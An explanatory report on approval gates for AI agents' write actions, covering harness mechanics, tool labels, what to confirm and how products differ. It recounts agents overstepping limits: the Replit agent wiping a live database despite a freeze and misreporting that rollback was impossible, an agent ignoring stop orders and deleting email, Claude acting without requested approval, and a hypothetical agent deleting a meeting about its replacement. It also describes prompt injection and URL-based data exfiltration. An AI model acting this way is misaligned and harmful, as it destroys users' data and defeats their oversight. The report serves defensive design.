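# Human approval for AI agents' write actions: what to confirm, how well people review, and what false alarms cost

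## Why do an agent's write actions need a check?

Human approval is a safeguard for AI agents, which act through other software as well as answer questions. Before an agent sends a message, deletes a file or changes a record, the software around it pauses (an approval gate) and prompts a person to allow or refuse the step (an approval request). Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found approval gates in 15 of the 21 agent products they examined as of April 2026. People who answer many approval requests tend to stop reading them closely (approval fatigue), and developers have begun to hand part of the checking to other models.

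### Agents, tool calls and tool outputs

Researchers have no agreed definition of an agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by Claude's developer Anthropic, offers a workable one, describing an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. The core of an agent is a large language model, which on its own only takes in text and produces text. A surrounding program, the harness, carries out the actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes how the two work together. The harness gives the model a list of tools. The model writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and the details to use with it. The harness executes the call and returns the result, the tool output, to the model as text, and the model writes its next call. One session can run through hundreds of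 these rounds.

A tool call has no effect until the harness executes it, so the harness can hold it back. The loop is vulnerable because tool outputs enter the model's context alongside the user's instructions, and language models cannot reliably tell the two apart.

Suppose a small company uses an AI agent as an office assistant. The agent can read a customer database and a shared inbox that anyone can email. It can also send email, delete calendar entries and update customer records. An employee types, "Cancel Friday's call with the Hartley account and let them know." The agent searches the inbox for the thread, looks up the customer's record, deletes the calendar entry and sends an email. The last two steps are write actions, meaning tool calls that change something outside the agent's own context, while the first two only read information.

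Few tool calls are irreversible. Anthropic sampled 998,481 of them from its business customers' traffic and had Claude classify each one. About 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. These are a model's estimates about one provider's traffic, and nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where much of the work is easy to undo. An assistant that mainly answers customers' email would have a much higher share of irreversible calls. Even in this sample, 0.8% is about 8,000 calls, which a check must separate from the other 990,000.

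### Where reading shades into writing

The Model Context Protocol (2026), a shared standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a tool's author attach four yes-or-no labels, covering whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive or only additive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool reaches outside parties. The protocol treats an unlabelled tool as the worst case, one that writes, may make destructive changes, and reaches outside parties. Software that uses the labels can then allow a read but ask for confirmation before a deletion.

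The labels fit most of the office assistant's tools. Searching the inbox is a read. Deleting a calendar entry is destructive, and so is updating a customer record if the new value overwrites the old one. Sending email fits less well because it only adds a message, but that message can't be recalled. A tool's author can also label it read-only even if it deletes files, so the protocol treats every label as a hint and requires software to distrust labels unless they come from a trusted source.

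Even with accurate labels, some reads carry information out. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safse when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains how this happens with web pages. To load a page, a browser or agent sends the page's address to the site, and sites commonly log these addresses. An attacker can therefore try to trick an agent into requesting an address on the attacker's site that ends with, say, a customer's phone number, then read the number in the log. The user may see nothing, since the request can happen in the background while the agent loads an image or previews a link. Limiting agents to a list of reputable sites helps only partly, because many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere. OpenAI lets its agents load an address automatically only if an independent web index has already recorded that exact address as public. Otherwise, the agent tries a different site, or the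 user sees a warning before the page loads.

Running a script is worse, because the command shows little about what the script will do. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent that runs an ordinary build command, which turns source code into a working program, on a project with one malicious component. The component's build script silently reads the user's private login key and changes the user's system settings. A person asked to approve the command would see only the name of a routine command. Many different commands can also have the same effect. If a harness blocks the usual deletion command, an agent can still delete the file with one line of Python code.

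Risk also depends on which tools an agent has in combination. According to the Model Context Protocol post, a tool that searches email is neither safe nor dangerous by itself. The software developer Simon Willison calls three capabilities together the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. Untrusted content is any text that someone other than the agent's user could have written. An agent with all three can read an attacker's message, follow its instructions to retrieve private data, and send that data out. The office assistant is an ordinary agent, and it has all three through a customer database, an inbox open to strangers and a send button.

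### Four reasons an agent takes a harmful action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a March 2026 engineering post about its coding agent, lists four reasons an agent might do something dangerous.

The first is overeagerness, where the agent understands the user's goal but goes further in pursuing it than the user would approve. A later post, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), describes a case at the company. When an upload of a report to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead, and an automated check stopped it. Overeager actions are hard to spot because each one looks like, and partly is, reasonable problem-solving.

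An agent makes an honest mistake when it misjudges an action's blast radius, which is how much damage the action can do if it is wrong. For example, the office assistant might delete a calendar entry that it takes for one person's private copy, when the entry is shared and disappears from twelve calendars. Some cases could count as either an honest mistake or overeagerness. In another of Anthropic's examples, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent looked through the jobs on a computing cluster and tried to delete the one with the most similar name.

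Another reason is prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in text that the agent will read. The attack is called indirect prompt injection when the text arrives through a tool output, such as an email or a web page. In tests that Anthropic published in August 2025, Claude was working through a user's inbox in a browser when it read a malicious email posing as a message from the user's employer. The email asked for emails to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene", and Claude deleted the user's emails without asking for confirmation. Across 123 test cases of this general kind, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time before Anthropic added its defences. Those results are for an older model with no protection, so they are better evidence of how the attack works than of today's risk.

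The last reason is that the model may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it was not seeing this in practice, though it evaluates every model for it before release. Anthropic was judging its own products, and only as of that date. In a hypothetical case, an office assistant deletes the calendar entry for the meeting at which staff were going to decide whether to replace it.

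A check on actions works without identifying which of the four cases applies. Refusing the deletion is equally effective whether the agent is confused or hijacked.

Nobody has a reliable rate for either agent errors or attacks, but Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, dated from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents that misused the files on a user's machine. In 130 of them, the model took an action that did not match what the user wanted. Sometimes it pursued the wrong goal, as when an agent deleted files that it should have archived. Sometimes it had the right goal but acted too broadly, and sometimes it used a tool incorrectly. For example, one agent tried to delete a file named "~", which also stands for the user's home directory, and deleted the home directory. Prompt injection figured in 21 reports, so ordinary errors outnumber attacks by about six to one in this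 collection. The true ratio may be lower, because people report only what they notice and attackers who steal passwords try to avoid detection.

A check should come before the action because, in the same reports, 40% of the harms with a known outcome could not be fully undone. The agent also carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of the cases where its reaction was known, so people can't rely on it to report its own damage.

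### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who build software businesses, was developing an app with Replit's AI agent. He had declared a freeze, which barred the agent from changing anything without his permission. The agent still ran destructive commands on the live database, erasing data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). SaaStr later wrote that the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback would not restore the data. He tried one anyway and it worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025).

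Most of the detail comes from Lemkin himself, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the central fact and called it unacceptable. The cause is less clear, and could have been either overeagerness or an honest mistake. The agent wrote that it had panicked at empty query results, but a language model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, especially since this agent had just been wrong about the rollback.

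The deletion was possible because development work and live customer data shared a database that the agent could write to. Wang and colleagues likewise trace the incident to an overly broad sandbox, the isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach. The freeze was written in the agent's instructions, but nothing in the software enforced it. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, improving its rollback system and starting work on a planning-only mode for the agent.

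Something similar happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, with a setup much closer to the office assistant. She had told an agent to ask for confirmation before acting on her email. It had worked as intended for weeks on a test inbox, but on her real one it acted without asking, and she had to run to the computer to stop it. Goldman (2026), in Fortune, reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete emails. According to the database entry, the instruction to ask was lost when the harness condensed a long session to save space. Zhong and colleagues found 28 reports in which instructions were lost this way, and 38 in which the agent did not follow them. An approval gate is code in the harness, so it holds the action even if the model has lost the instruction to ask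 or doesn't follow it.

### Two places for a check

An agent's actions can be checked at two points. An injection classifier, a model that scores incoming text for planted instructions, can screen tool output before the agent reads it. A person or an action classifier, a model that judges what the agent is about to do, can refuse a tool call before it runs. Anthropic checks at both points in Claude Code.

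Screening what the agent reads addresses prompt injection but none of the other three causes. For example, an overeager agent can delete something it shouldn't even when nothing in the inbox is malicious. A check on actions covers all four causes and gives a second chance to stop an attack that got past the screening. But by then the planted text may already have redirected the agent, and the reviewer has to recognise the harm from the proposed action.

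Either check can go wrong in two directions. It can raise a false alarm over something harmless, a false positive, or let something dangerous through, a false negative. With the office assistant, the errors look like this:

| Where the check stands | False positive | False negative |
|---|---|---|
| On what the agent reads (tool outputs) | The check flags a harmless email in which a customer writes "please ignore my last message and cancel the order" | The check passes an email with hidden instructions to forward the customer list |
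| On what the agent does (actions) | The check refuses a routine confirmation email that the user asked for | The check allows the deletion of a calendar entry that the whole office shares |

The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless items that a check flags, and the false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of dangerous items that it lets through. For a check on actions, the catch rate is the share of dangerous actions that the reviewer, whether a person or a model, refuses, or one minus the FNR. In practice, making a given check stricter lowers the FNR but raises the FPR.

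A false positive rate (FPR) is hard to interpret without knowing which items it covers. The office assistant may read fifty emails for every one it sends, so a 1% FPR on tool outputs produces far more false alarms than a 1% FPR on actions. The alarms also have different effects in Claude Code, where a flag on a tool output adds a warning to the agent's context and lets the work continue, while a flag on an action can block the action.

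## How does a confirmation step work inside an agent?

The office assistant has found the Hartley thread and deleted Friday's calendar entry. To tell the customer, the model writes a tool call that names the email tool and specifies the recipient, subject and text. No email has gone out yet. A harness with an approval gate can now run the call, refuse it or hold it for a person to review.

### From proposal to execution

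*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) sets out an order in which the harness checks fixed deny rules, then fixed allow rules, and sends any remaining actions to a person. A deny rule might stop the assistant from emailing the customer list to any outside address, while an allow rule might let it search the inbox. Because the deny rules come first, a careless allow rule can't permit an action that the company has forbidden. The Hartley email matches neither kind of rule, so the harness asks a person to approve it.

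These rules should be written in ordinary code. Amazon Web Services' guidance *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns against letting a language model decide how risky a request is if that model reads the same untrusted content as the agent. An attacker's email could cause the model to rate the request as low-risk. A model can still rate the risk if rule-based code rechecks its rating.

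The harness then pauses the run. Mistral AI's developer guide, *Human-in-the-loop*, describes one version of this step. Instead of running the tool, Mistral's service returns a record with the tool's name, its arguments, an identifier for the call and the status "pending". The developer lists by name the tools that need approval, so if the email tool is listed, an email to a colleague needs approval just as an email to a stranger does.

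A person may take seconds or days to answer, so the harness has to save enough state to resume the task. A program built on Mistral's software can store the pending calls in a database. It also needs to keep the results of any tools that ran before the pause, so that the model has the full context when the task resumes. *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, describes a pause that can last for months without keeping the agent running.

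The employee now sees an approval request that shows at least the email's recipient and text. Her answer goes back to the harness with the call's identifier. If she chooses "Allow", the harness lets that call proceed with the arguments it had when it was stopped.

Cloudflare also handles agents that write a short program to make many tool calls at once. Its gate pauses the program just before a call that needs approval. The person sees the actual call and its arguments, which is more informative than being asked to approve the whole program. After approval, the software reruns the program from the start but takes the results of finished calls from a log, so an email sent before the pause isn't sent again.

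Finally, the harness runs the approved call and records what happened. AWS recommends logging the reviewer's identity, the operation, the decision, any escalation, and the times of the request and the answer. The times can reveal careless review that the decisions alone wouldn't show, since someone who approves forty long emails in two minutes probably isn't reading them.

### Refusals, delays and changed arguments

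If the employee refuses, Mistral's service doesn't run the tool, and the model continues without its result. The refusal applies only to that call, so the model may still try to reach the same goal by proposing a shorter email or using another tool. Giving a reason, such as "wrong contact at Hartley", helps the model correct the mistake.

Several tool calls can also be pending at once, and a person can allow some and refuse others. If the assistant had proposed the calendar deletion and the email together, an employee who allowed only the email would have told the customer that the call was cancelled but left it in the calendar.

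An agent also needs a rule for when nobody answers an approval request. AWS lists waiting indefinitely as a common mistake and recommends a deadline, a backup reviewer and a safe default, which is usually to block the action. Cloudflare's sample code for expense claims sends a reminder after four hours, alerts a manager after 24, and lets the approval step expire after seven days. Blocking can cause problems too. If the blocked action is an email about a cancelled call, the customer may still turn up for it. But if silence counted as approval, an attacker could get an action approved just by submitting the request while the reviewers were asleep.

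An approval should lapse if the arguments change. If the model adds a second recipient after the employee has said yes, it has to write a new call, and the old approval applies only to the old call's identifier. The risk is greater when other software can edit the call. One AWS option sends the proposed call to the company's own application, which can change the arguments before anything runs. If the application edits an email without showing the employee the new version, the customer receives an email the employee didn't approve.

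An action can change while the request waits for approval, even if its arguments stay the same. For example, if an email attaches a file by name, someone can change the file during the wait. The harness can guard against this by saving a copy of the file with the request and sending that copy.

An agent that runs overnight may have no one to ask. The harness can hold the call until morning, refuse it, contact someone on duty, pass the decision to a model reviewer, or skip the check. Huang and Zhou note that Claude Code has a "bypassPermissions" mode with no gates, so any protection has to come from the sandbox and the limits on the agent's accounts.

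### Gates in code and gates in instructions

All of this assumes that the harness asks for confirmation. A user can also tell the model to ask first, as Summer Yue did. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, she told her agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". This instruction was only text in the chat. The agent later wrote that it had trashed and archived hundreds of emails without showing her a plan. The account comes from Yue's own posts and screenshots.

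Her attempts to stop the agent had the same weakness, because they depended on the model to follow them. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that she ordered it to stop twice, in different words, before she ended its processes by hand. Other users told her afterwards that OpenClaw, the program running the agent, has a plain "stop" command in its code. If they were right, that command would have worked on the program directly, without relying on the model.

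Afterwards, the agent saved a rule in its memory file that it must show a plan and get approval before acting. According to Tom's Hardware, this file, unlike the lost instruction, survives when the harness condenses a session. But the rule works only if the model follows it. Wang and colleagues make the same criticism of the instruction files that coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor read, and compare relying on them to asking the agent to promise to behave. A planted instruction can also mislead the model that is supposed to enforce the rule.

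Telling a model to ask is still useful, because the model can ask questions that a rule about tools can't trigger. For example, the assistant might find two contacts named Hartley and ask which one the employee means. But the instruction shouldn't be the only safeguard on an action that's hard to undo.

### Tool labels and how far to trust them

To apply its rules, the harness needs to know what each tool does. A company knows this about tools it wrote itself, but agents often use tools from other developers. This is the purpose of the Model Context Protocol's four labels, which the protocol calls annotations. A March 2026 post by the Model Context Protocol project gives their default values and the ways in which software can use them:

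| Label | Value if the author leaves it out | Possible use | In the office assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | False | Skip the approval request if true | True for searching the inbox |
| `destructiveHint` | True | Show a warning before running the tool | True for deleting a calendar entry |
| `idempotentHint` | False | Retry safely after a failure if true | False for sending email, because a retry sends a second copy |
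| `openWorldHint` | True | Treat the tool's output as untrusted content | True for searching the inbox, because strangers can write to it |

A call is "idempotent" if repeating it with the same arguments has no further effect. If the connection fails just after an approved call runs, the harness may have no record of whether the call succeeded. It can safely repeat an idempotent call, but it should check the sent folder before resending the Hartley email.

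When the protocol's designers discussed the labels, co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how software could use information it couldn't trust. They decided to let each program choose how much weight to give a label, based on what it knows about the source. A reasonable approach is to accept warnings from any source but reassurances only from trusted ones, because a false "read-only" label can let a deletion run without a request for approval, while a false "destructive" label causes an unnecessary request.

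In practice, many tools come without the labels, and programs differ in how strictly they apply the cautious defaults. Most programs treat the user's decision to install a tool as enough reason to trust it. As of March 2026, none displayed the labels in approval requests.

Accurate labels can also be too coarse, because they describe a tool rather than a particular call. The office assistant's record-updating tool has the same label whether it corrects a typo in a phone number or overwrites a customer's contract terms. The group working on the labels is considering evaluating some of them at the time of the call.

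The current specification of the Model Context Protocol (2026), dated 28 July, strongly recommends, but does not require, that there always be a person who can deny a tool call. It uses the word "should", which marks a strong recommendation in technical standards; a requirement would use "must".

### How long an approval lasts

An approval request often has options besides yes and no. The employee might be able to allow just this email, all emails until the session ends, or all emails from now on. The last option creates an allow rule, so the agent sends future emails without requesting approval.

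AWS points out that with a standing permission, a person exercises judgement when granting the permission instead of when the agent acts. When the employee clicks "always allow" on the Hartley email, she is also approving emails that nobody has written yet, and one of them might come from a planted instruction that arrives next month.

A narrower grant reduces this risk. AWS advises limiting each grant to a specific command, pattern of arguments or resource, and never granting a whole type of operation with no limit on the arguments. The employee might let the agent email meeting cancellations to addresses already in the customer database, but not send email in general. AWS also recommends that companies keep grants revocable and either exclude high-risk operations from them or ask for confirmation again at intervals.

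An agent's permissions tend to grow over time. Wang and colleagues found that each "always allow" click widens what an agent can do, and that products had no systematic way to narrow it again. Researchers have paid little attention to this problem. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems for controlling an agent's permissions. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, and two of those allowed changes only between sessions.

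### The user's approval and the administrator's

The employee knows whether she wanted to cancel the Hartley call, so she is the right person to approve the email. But she may not have the authority to approve a large refund to the same customer. In that case the company needs approval from someone who does, even if the agent has understood her request perfectly.

Michael and Roesner give the example of a customer service agent, which has to limit what its own users can do. A fraudster who asks such an agent to change the email address on someone else's account would also click "approve", so the approval shows only that the agent is doing what the fraudster wants.

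AWS recommends different mechanisms depending on who approves the action. If the user is also the approver, the application can show a yes-or-no question in the same conversation. If the reviewer is someone else, the workflow pauses and sends a one-time code, called a task token, to a separate approval application. That application returns the reviewer's decision with the token so that the right workflow resumes. For especially sensitive actions, Cloudflare's sample code requires several approvers and rejects a second approval from the same person.

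An administrator can also decide in advance by setting deny rules for the whole company. This takes no one's time when the action comes up, but a fixed rule can't make exceptions, even for a good reason.

### What products do in practice

Approval gates are one of several ways that products involve people. Of the 21 products Wang and colleagues studied, 15 had approval gates, 16 let users set boundaries, such as which folders an agent can open, and 14 let users write rules. All 21 used at least one of these methods. None automatically checked each action against the user's original request, a method Wang and colleagues call intent anchoring.

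The paper presents this as large-scale evidence that human participation is more reliable than automation. That goes too far, because the survey only records whether a product includes a feature, not how often people use it or how many mistakes they catch. Companies might also choose approval gates because they are easy to build.

Michael and Roesner tested how permissions work in five products from Anthropic and OpenAI between late May and early June 2026. They set up each product in a clean environment and, where it offered permissions, gave it access to a test Gmail account or a folder. They then asked for tasks such as drafting and sending an email, repeated them under each permission setting, and checked whether they could revoke the access.

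| Product | When it asked for approval | What the user couldn't control |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | By default, with a separate setting for each permission | Whether "Needs approval" always led to a request |
| Claude Cowork (desktop agent) | Before it gained access to files in a folder | Withdrawing that access within the app |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Before every action covered by a permission | Approving actions in advance |
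| ChatGPT, agent mode (remote browser) | The researchers found no permissions to set | What the agent did in the browser |
| Codex (desktop agent) | By default, with model review as an option | Using model review for some tools but not others |

The researchers set the creation of email drafts to "Needs approval" in the Claude chatbot, but Claude created a draft without asking. The browser's log marked the call as not requiring approval. When they asked why, Claude answered that it had inferred permission from their request. They reproduced the behaviour at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July.

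A draft does little harm until someone sends it. The researchers couldn't see the product's internal workings, but the log is still good evidence that the setting didn't do what its name suggests. The only stricter option was "Blocked", so users had no way to make Claude ask every time. The software apparently used the user's request to decide whether to ask for approval, which resembles the intent anchoring that Wang and colleagues did not find in any product.

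New sessions in Claude Cowork started without old permissions, but reopening an earlier session from the app's history restored the access granted in it. The researchers found no way to revoke that access permanently except through the computer's operating system, where possible, or by uninstalling the app.

The two modes of ChatGPT differed most sharply. In chat mode, the researchers had to approve every action that used their Gmail permission, but in agent mode, ChatGPT could open Gmail through its remote browser without requesting approval. Requiring approval for an email tool protects little if the agent can reach the same mailbox through a website.

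## Which operations should need confirmation?

A harness can hold any tool call for approval, so a company has to choose which calls are worth a person's time. OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used websites through its own browser, in January 2025. It sorted the agent's actions by how much harm a mistake could do and how easily someone could reverse it. The *Operator System Card* (2025) describes a trial of the agent, without its safeguards, on 100 tasks such as shopping and managing email. Operator made 13 errors, and a user could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five were an email to the wrong person, a medication reminder with the wrong date, a wrong food order, and two cases of removing labels from many emails at once.

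Operator's model is long out of date, so its error rate is a poor guide to today's agents. Its five serious errors are still useful because they were serious for different reasons. The email error was serious because a sent email can't be recalled, the label error because it involved so many labels, and the reminder error because someone might have followed the reminder.

### Six questions about an action

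Most of what makes an action worth a request comes down to six questions, which the table applies to the office assistant.

| Question | Sending an email | Deleting a calendar entry | Updating a customer record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can someone undo it? | No, once it has arrived | Yes, if the calendar keeps deleted entries | Yes, if the database keeps the old value |
| Does it leave the user's boundary? | Yes, if the recipient is outside the company | Yes, if the calendar notifies outside guests | Yes, if the customer can see the record |
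| How many items does it touch? | One for each recipient | One, or every entry in a repeating series | One, or every record that matches a filter |
| Does it change permissions or credentials? | Yes, if the email contains a link that grants access | Rarely | Yes, if the field is the address for password resets |
| Did the user name the target? | Yes for "email Dana Hartley"; no if the agent picked the contact | Yes for "Friday's call"; no for "old meetings" | Yes for "Hartley's phone number"; no for "fix the contact details" |
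| Has the agent read untrusted content? | A stranger's email may have supplied the address | A stranger's email may have asked for the deletion | A stranger's email may have supplied new bank details |

Whether someone can undo an action depends on the surrounding system as well as the action. Anthropic lets Claude Code edit a project's files without a check because programmers can review and reverse those edits through version control, which is software that stores earlier versions. But Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the current documentation for Claude Code, lists commands that the product blocks by default, and several of them discard changes that version control hasn't stored yet. These commands may affect the same files, but there is no copy of the changes to restore. A stored copy helps only if someone notices the mistake before the system deletes the copy.

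The user's boundary includes the people and systems the user already trusts with the information. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, Claude Code's boundary covers only the project's folder and the online copies linked to it until the user or company adds more. An upload that is routine when it goes to a private project can be a leak when it goes to a public one. For the office assistant, a company might draw the boundary around its own email domain. Writing to customers would then cross the boundary even though it is part of the assistant's job, so crossing the boundary can't be the only reason to ask for confirmation.

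Some actions send information without appearing to. OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers whose agents operate websites and desktop programs, counts typing sensitive data into a web form as transmitting it. The agent should therefore ask for confirmation before it types, since asking only at "submit" may be too late.

A mistake does more damage when it affects many items. In one session at Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, which are units of running software, and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. A command that selects items by a pattern is especially risky because it doesn't show how many items match. Claude Code's default rules reflect this risk by blocking the agent from deleting files in a shared temporary folder by age or name pattern. The block doesn't apply when the agent names a specific file.

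Changes to permissions and credentials should need approval even when they are small, because they last beyond the task and widen what someone can do later. In another of Anthropic's cases, an employee asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. OpenAI tells developers to require confirmation every time before an agent changes account permissions, sharing settings or lasting access such as an API key (a password for software), and to make the user take over for the final step of changing a password. The office assistant could do similar damage in one call by adding a rule that forwards incoming mail to another address, and the user would see nothing different the next morning.

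Requests are often vague, so it is harder to judge whether the user named the target. According to Anthropic's documentation, "clean up the repo" does not authorise Claude to force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, but "force-push this branch" does. In a real case, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work on a project). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected some by a pattern in their names and issued a delete command. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

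Permission also has to come from the user's own words. OpenAI advises developers to treat pasted text and uploaded documents as third-party content, even though the user supplied them. If the employee pastes in a customer's email that ends "please delete my account", that request is the customer's, and she may not want to grant it.

The need for confirmation also depends on what the agent has read. Chi, in *Human-in-the-loop for every write tool*, a post for the agent software company Archestra, argues that trust should depend on an agent's inputs rather than on the agent itself. An agent can send invoices correctly for a month and then, after reading one planted instruction, send the next invoice to an attacker. A long record of good behaviour is therefore a weak reason to stop asking for confirmation.

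The answer to this question is nearly always yes for the office assistant, because it reads an inbox open to strangers. It is more useful to ask whether untrusted text supplied a detail of the action, such as the recipient, the amount or the account number. By that test, an email needs closer review if its recipient's address came from an incoming message, but not if the address came from the customer database.

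### Hard cases

Suppose the employee asks the assistant to tell a colleague, Priya, that the Hartley call is off. Little can go wrong with this email. Chi suggests letting emails to the company's own domain go out without confirmation, but later in the same post he writes that sending email should never be exempt. An email's recipients and content are a better guide to whether it needs approval than the tool used to send it. A two-line email to one colleague the employee named can go out without approval. A reply-all that includes someone outside the company should wait for approval, and so should a reply with an attachment the agent chose.

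A bulk update of one field is the opposite case, because many trivial changes add up to a significant one. If the assistant sets the "region" field on 400 customer records, it may overwrite values that a colleague entered by hand, and the company can't recover them unless the database kept them. The assistant should ask for confirmation once for the whole batch. Chi gives the example of an agent about to send 217 emails, where a single request can show the size of the list and a few samples. At 16 seconds per request, approving each email separately would take the employee 58 minutes. OpenAI likewise tells developers to group risky actions that are imminent and well defined, but to leave out later steps that are still unclear.

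A soft delete moves an item to a trash folder, where the user can restore it until the system empties the folder. An agent therefore hardly needs to ask before trashing a single item that the user named. Claude still asks by default before it shares, moves or trashes a file in Google Drive, according to Tom's Guide's *Claude can now send Gmail emails*. Asking first makes sense for shared folders, where a file that one person can easily restore may still disappear for everyone else during the working day. It also makes sense for large numbers of items, because the user would have to work out which ones to restore.

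Asking for confirmation before the assistant drafts an email in the employee's own mailbox adds little, because the draft reaches nobody and the employee has to look at it anyway before she sends it. A draft written elsewhere may need confirmation. If the assistant drafts a message in the contact form on a supplier's website, the site may be able to record the text as the assistant types it. Under OpenAI's definition, that draft is already a transmission if it contains sensitive data.

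A calendar invitation to an outsider works like an email. Chi would consider letting an agent add events to the user's own calendar without asking, but he points out that an invitation notifies its recipient and can't be unsent. In many calendar programs the same tool does both, and the only difference is whether the guest list is empty. With a single rule for that tool, the user would have to either confirm every dentist appointment or let the agent write to outsiders without approval, so the harness has to check the guest list. It has to do the same for deletions, because removing Friday's entry may send the Hartley contact a cancellation notice before the assistant has emailed them.

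### Three published rules

The simplest rule is to confirm every write. Glean, which sells search and agents to companies, follows this rule by default for agents in its web app. According to Glean's *Human-in-the-loop confirmations for write tools*, the software pauses before every step that creates or changes data in another system, including drafting an email. A step can skip the pause only if an administrator has made the tool eligible and the agent's builder has chosen to skip confirmation. These settings can also exempt deletions, because Glean doesn't automatically exclude destructive tools.

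Operator followed a narrower rule. Willison's *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* reproduces part of OpenAI's instructions to the model, from a copy Johann Rehberger obtained. Under these instructions, the agent had to ask before "the final step of any task with external side effects", such as a purchase, a deletion, an edit or a message. It was not to ask about intermediate steps, such as adding an item to a shopping cart. One request could therefore cover a whole task, and it came when the user could see the finished result.

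Operator relied on the model to follow its confirmation rule. In a test of 607 tasks, the model asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that needed it. OpenAI (2025) reported that a newer model raised this to 94%, and to 100% for financial transactions. OpenAI also estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from the model's mistakes by about 90%. But a confirmation request prevents a mistake only if the user notices the mistake. Since the model asked in 92% of the cases that needed it, a 90% reduction would require users to catch nearly every mistake they were asked to confirm, which is far better than people have done in later tests.

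The third approach is to let most actions run and block certain categories. Anthropic's auto mode, the setting in which a model reviews Claude Code's actions, had more than twenty block rules at launch in March 2026. They fell into four groups:

- destroying data beyond recovery, or sending internal data outside
- weakening security, for example by switching off logs or changing the agent's own permissions
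- trusting things the agent has no reason to trust, such as code from an unknown source or login details it happened to find
- bypassing review or affecting other people, for example by changing shared resources that the agent didn't create

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar option. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists four kinds of action that the reviewing model should block: sending private data or credentials to untrusted destinations, searching for credentials, weakening security in a broad or lasting way, and destructive actions with a significant risk of irreversible damage. The two lists overlap heavily. The main difference is that OpenAI's summary has no category for effects on other people. Codex reviews only actions that would otherwise need a person's approval, so actions the sandbox already permits run without review.

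The next table applies the rules to the office assistant. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their categories for coding agents, so the last two columns are an interpretation of the published rules, not a record of what the products did. "Block" means the reviewing model refuses the action and the agent tries another approach, usually without involving the user.

| Action | Confirm every write | Confirm the last step (Operator, 2025) | Anthropic's categories | OpenAI's categories in Codex |
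|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft the Hartley email | Ask | Run | Run | Run |
| Send it to the contact the employee named | Ask | Ask | Run | Run |
| Delete the entry the employee named | Ask | Ask | Run | Run |
| Delete a shared entry that the agent picked | Ask | Ask | Block | Run, if someone can restore it |
| Change one field in 400 records without a clear instruction | Ask, once for the batch if the product groups requests | Ask | Block | Block, if nobody can restore the old values |
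| Send the customer list to a stranger | Ask | Ask | Block | Block |

The rules differ most on actions the employee has just requested. Under either of the confirmation rules, the assistant still asks her before deleting Friday's entry and emailing the Hartley contact. Under the category rules, her request counts as permission if it is specific enough. OpenAI says its reviewer can approve even high-risk actions if the user has sufficiently authorised them. Asking again protects her if the assistant has found the wrong Friday call, but otherwise it makes her give the same instruction twice.

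For the customer list, the confirmation rules are more permissive than Anthropic's because they leave the decision to a person, who may click "Allow" without reading. Anthropic's hard rules block sending data outside the company, even when the user explicitly requests it. A user who still wants to send the data has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

### Current product rules

OpenAI's current guide for developers sorts actions into three levels, whereas Operator's prompt had one main rule. The user must take over to finish changing a password or to get past a browser's security warning. The agent must ask immediately before it deletes data, sends a message, makes a payment, installs new software or changes permissions. For less risky steps, such as logging in to a site the user asked for or uploading or renaming a file, permission in the original request is enough. Under this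 guide, the agent would have to ask just before sending the Hartley email, but under OpenAI's Codex documentation, the reviewer can accept the employee's original instruction.

Anthropic also varies its rules by product. In its guide to Claude's browser extension, it bars some actions in every mode, including purchases and permanent deletion of files. On some websites, it requires approval for every action. In an update dated 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Rules that began in a programming tool will then apply to a lot of ordinary office work.

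Category rules also change quickly. In March 2026, auto mode blocked Claude from pushing changes directly to a project's main branch because this skips review by colleagues. Anthropic later relaxed the rule, and such pushes now run by default unless another rule blocks their content. A later version also added a restriction, blocking Claude from posting links to public sharing services when the web address contains the shared content. A company that relies on a vendor's categories needs to recheck them after updates.

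### When a request is worth its cost

The six questions help to identify risky actions, but they don't settle how much risk justifies an interruption. A simple rule compares the loss that a request is likely to prevent with the cost of making it. Ask when

p × d × L > c

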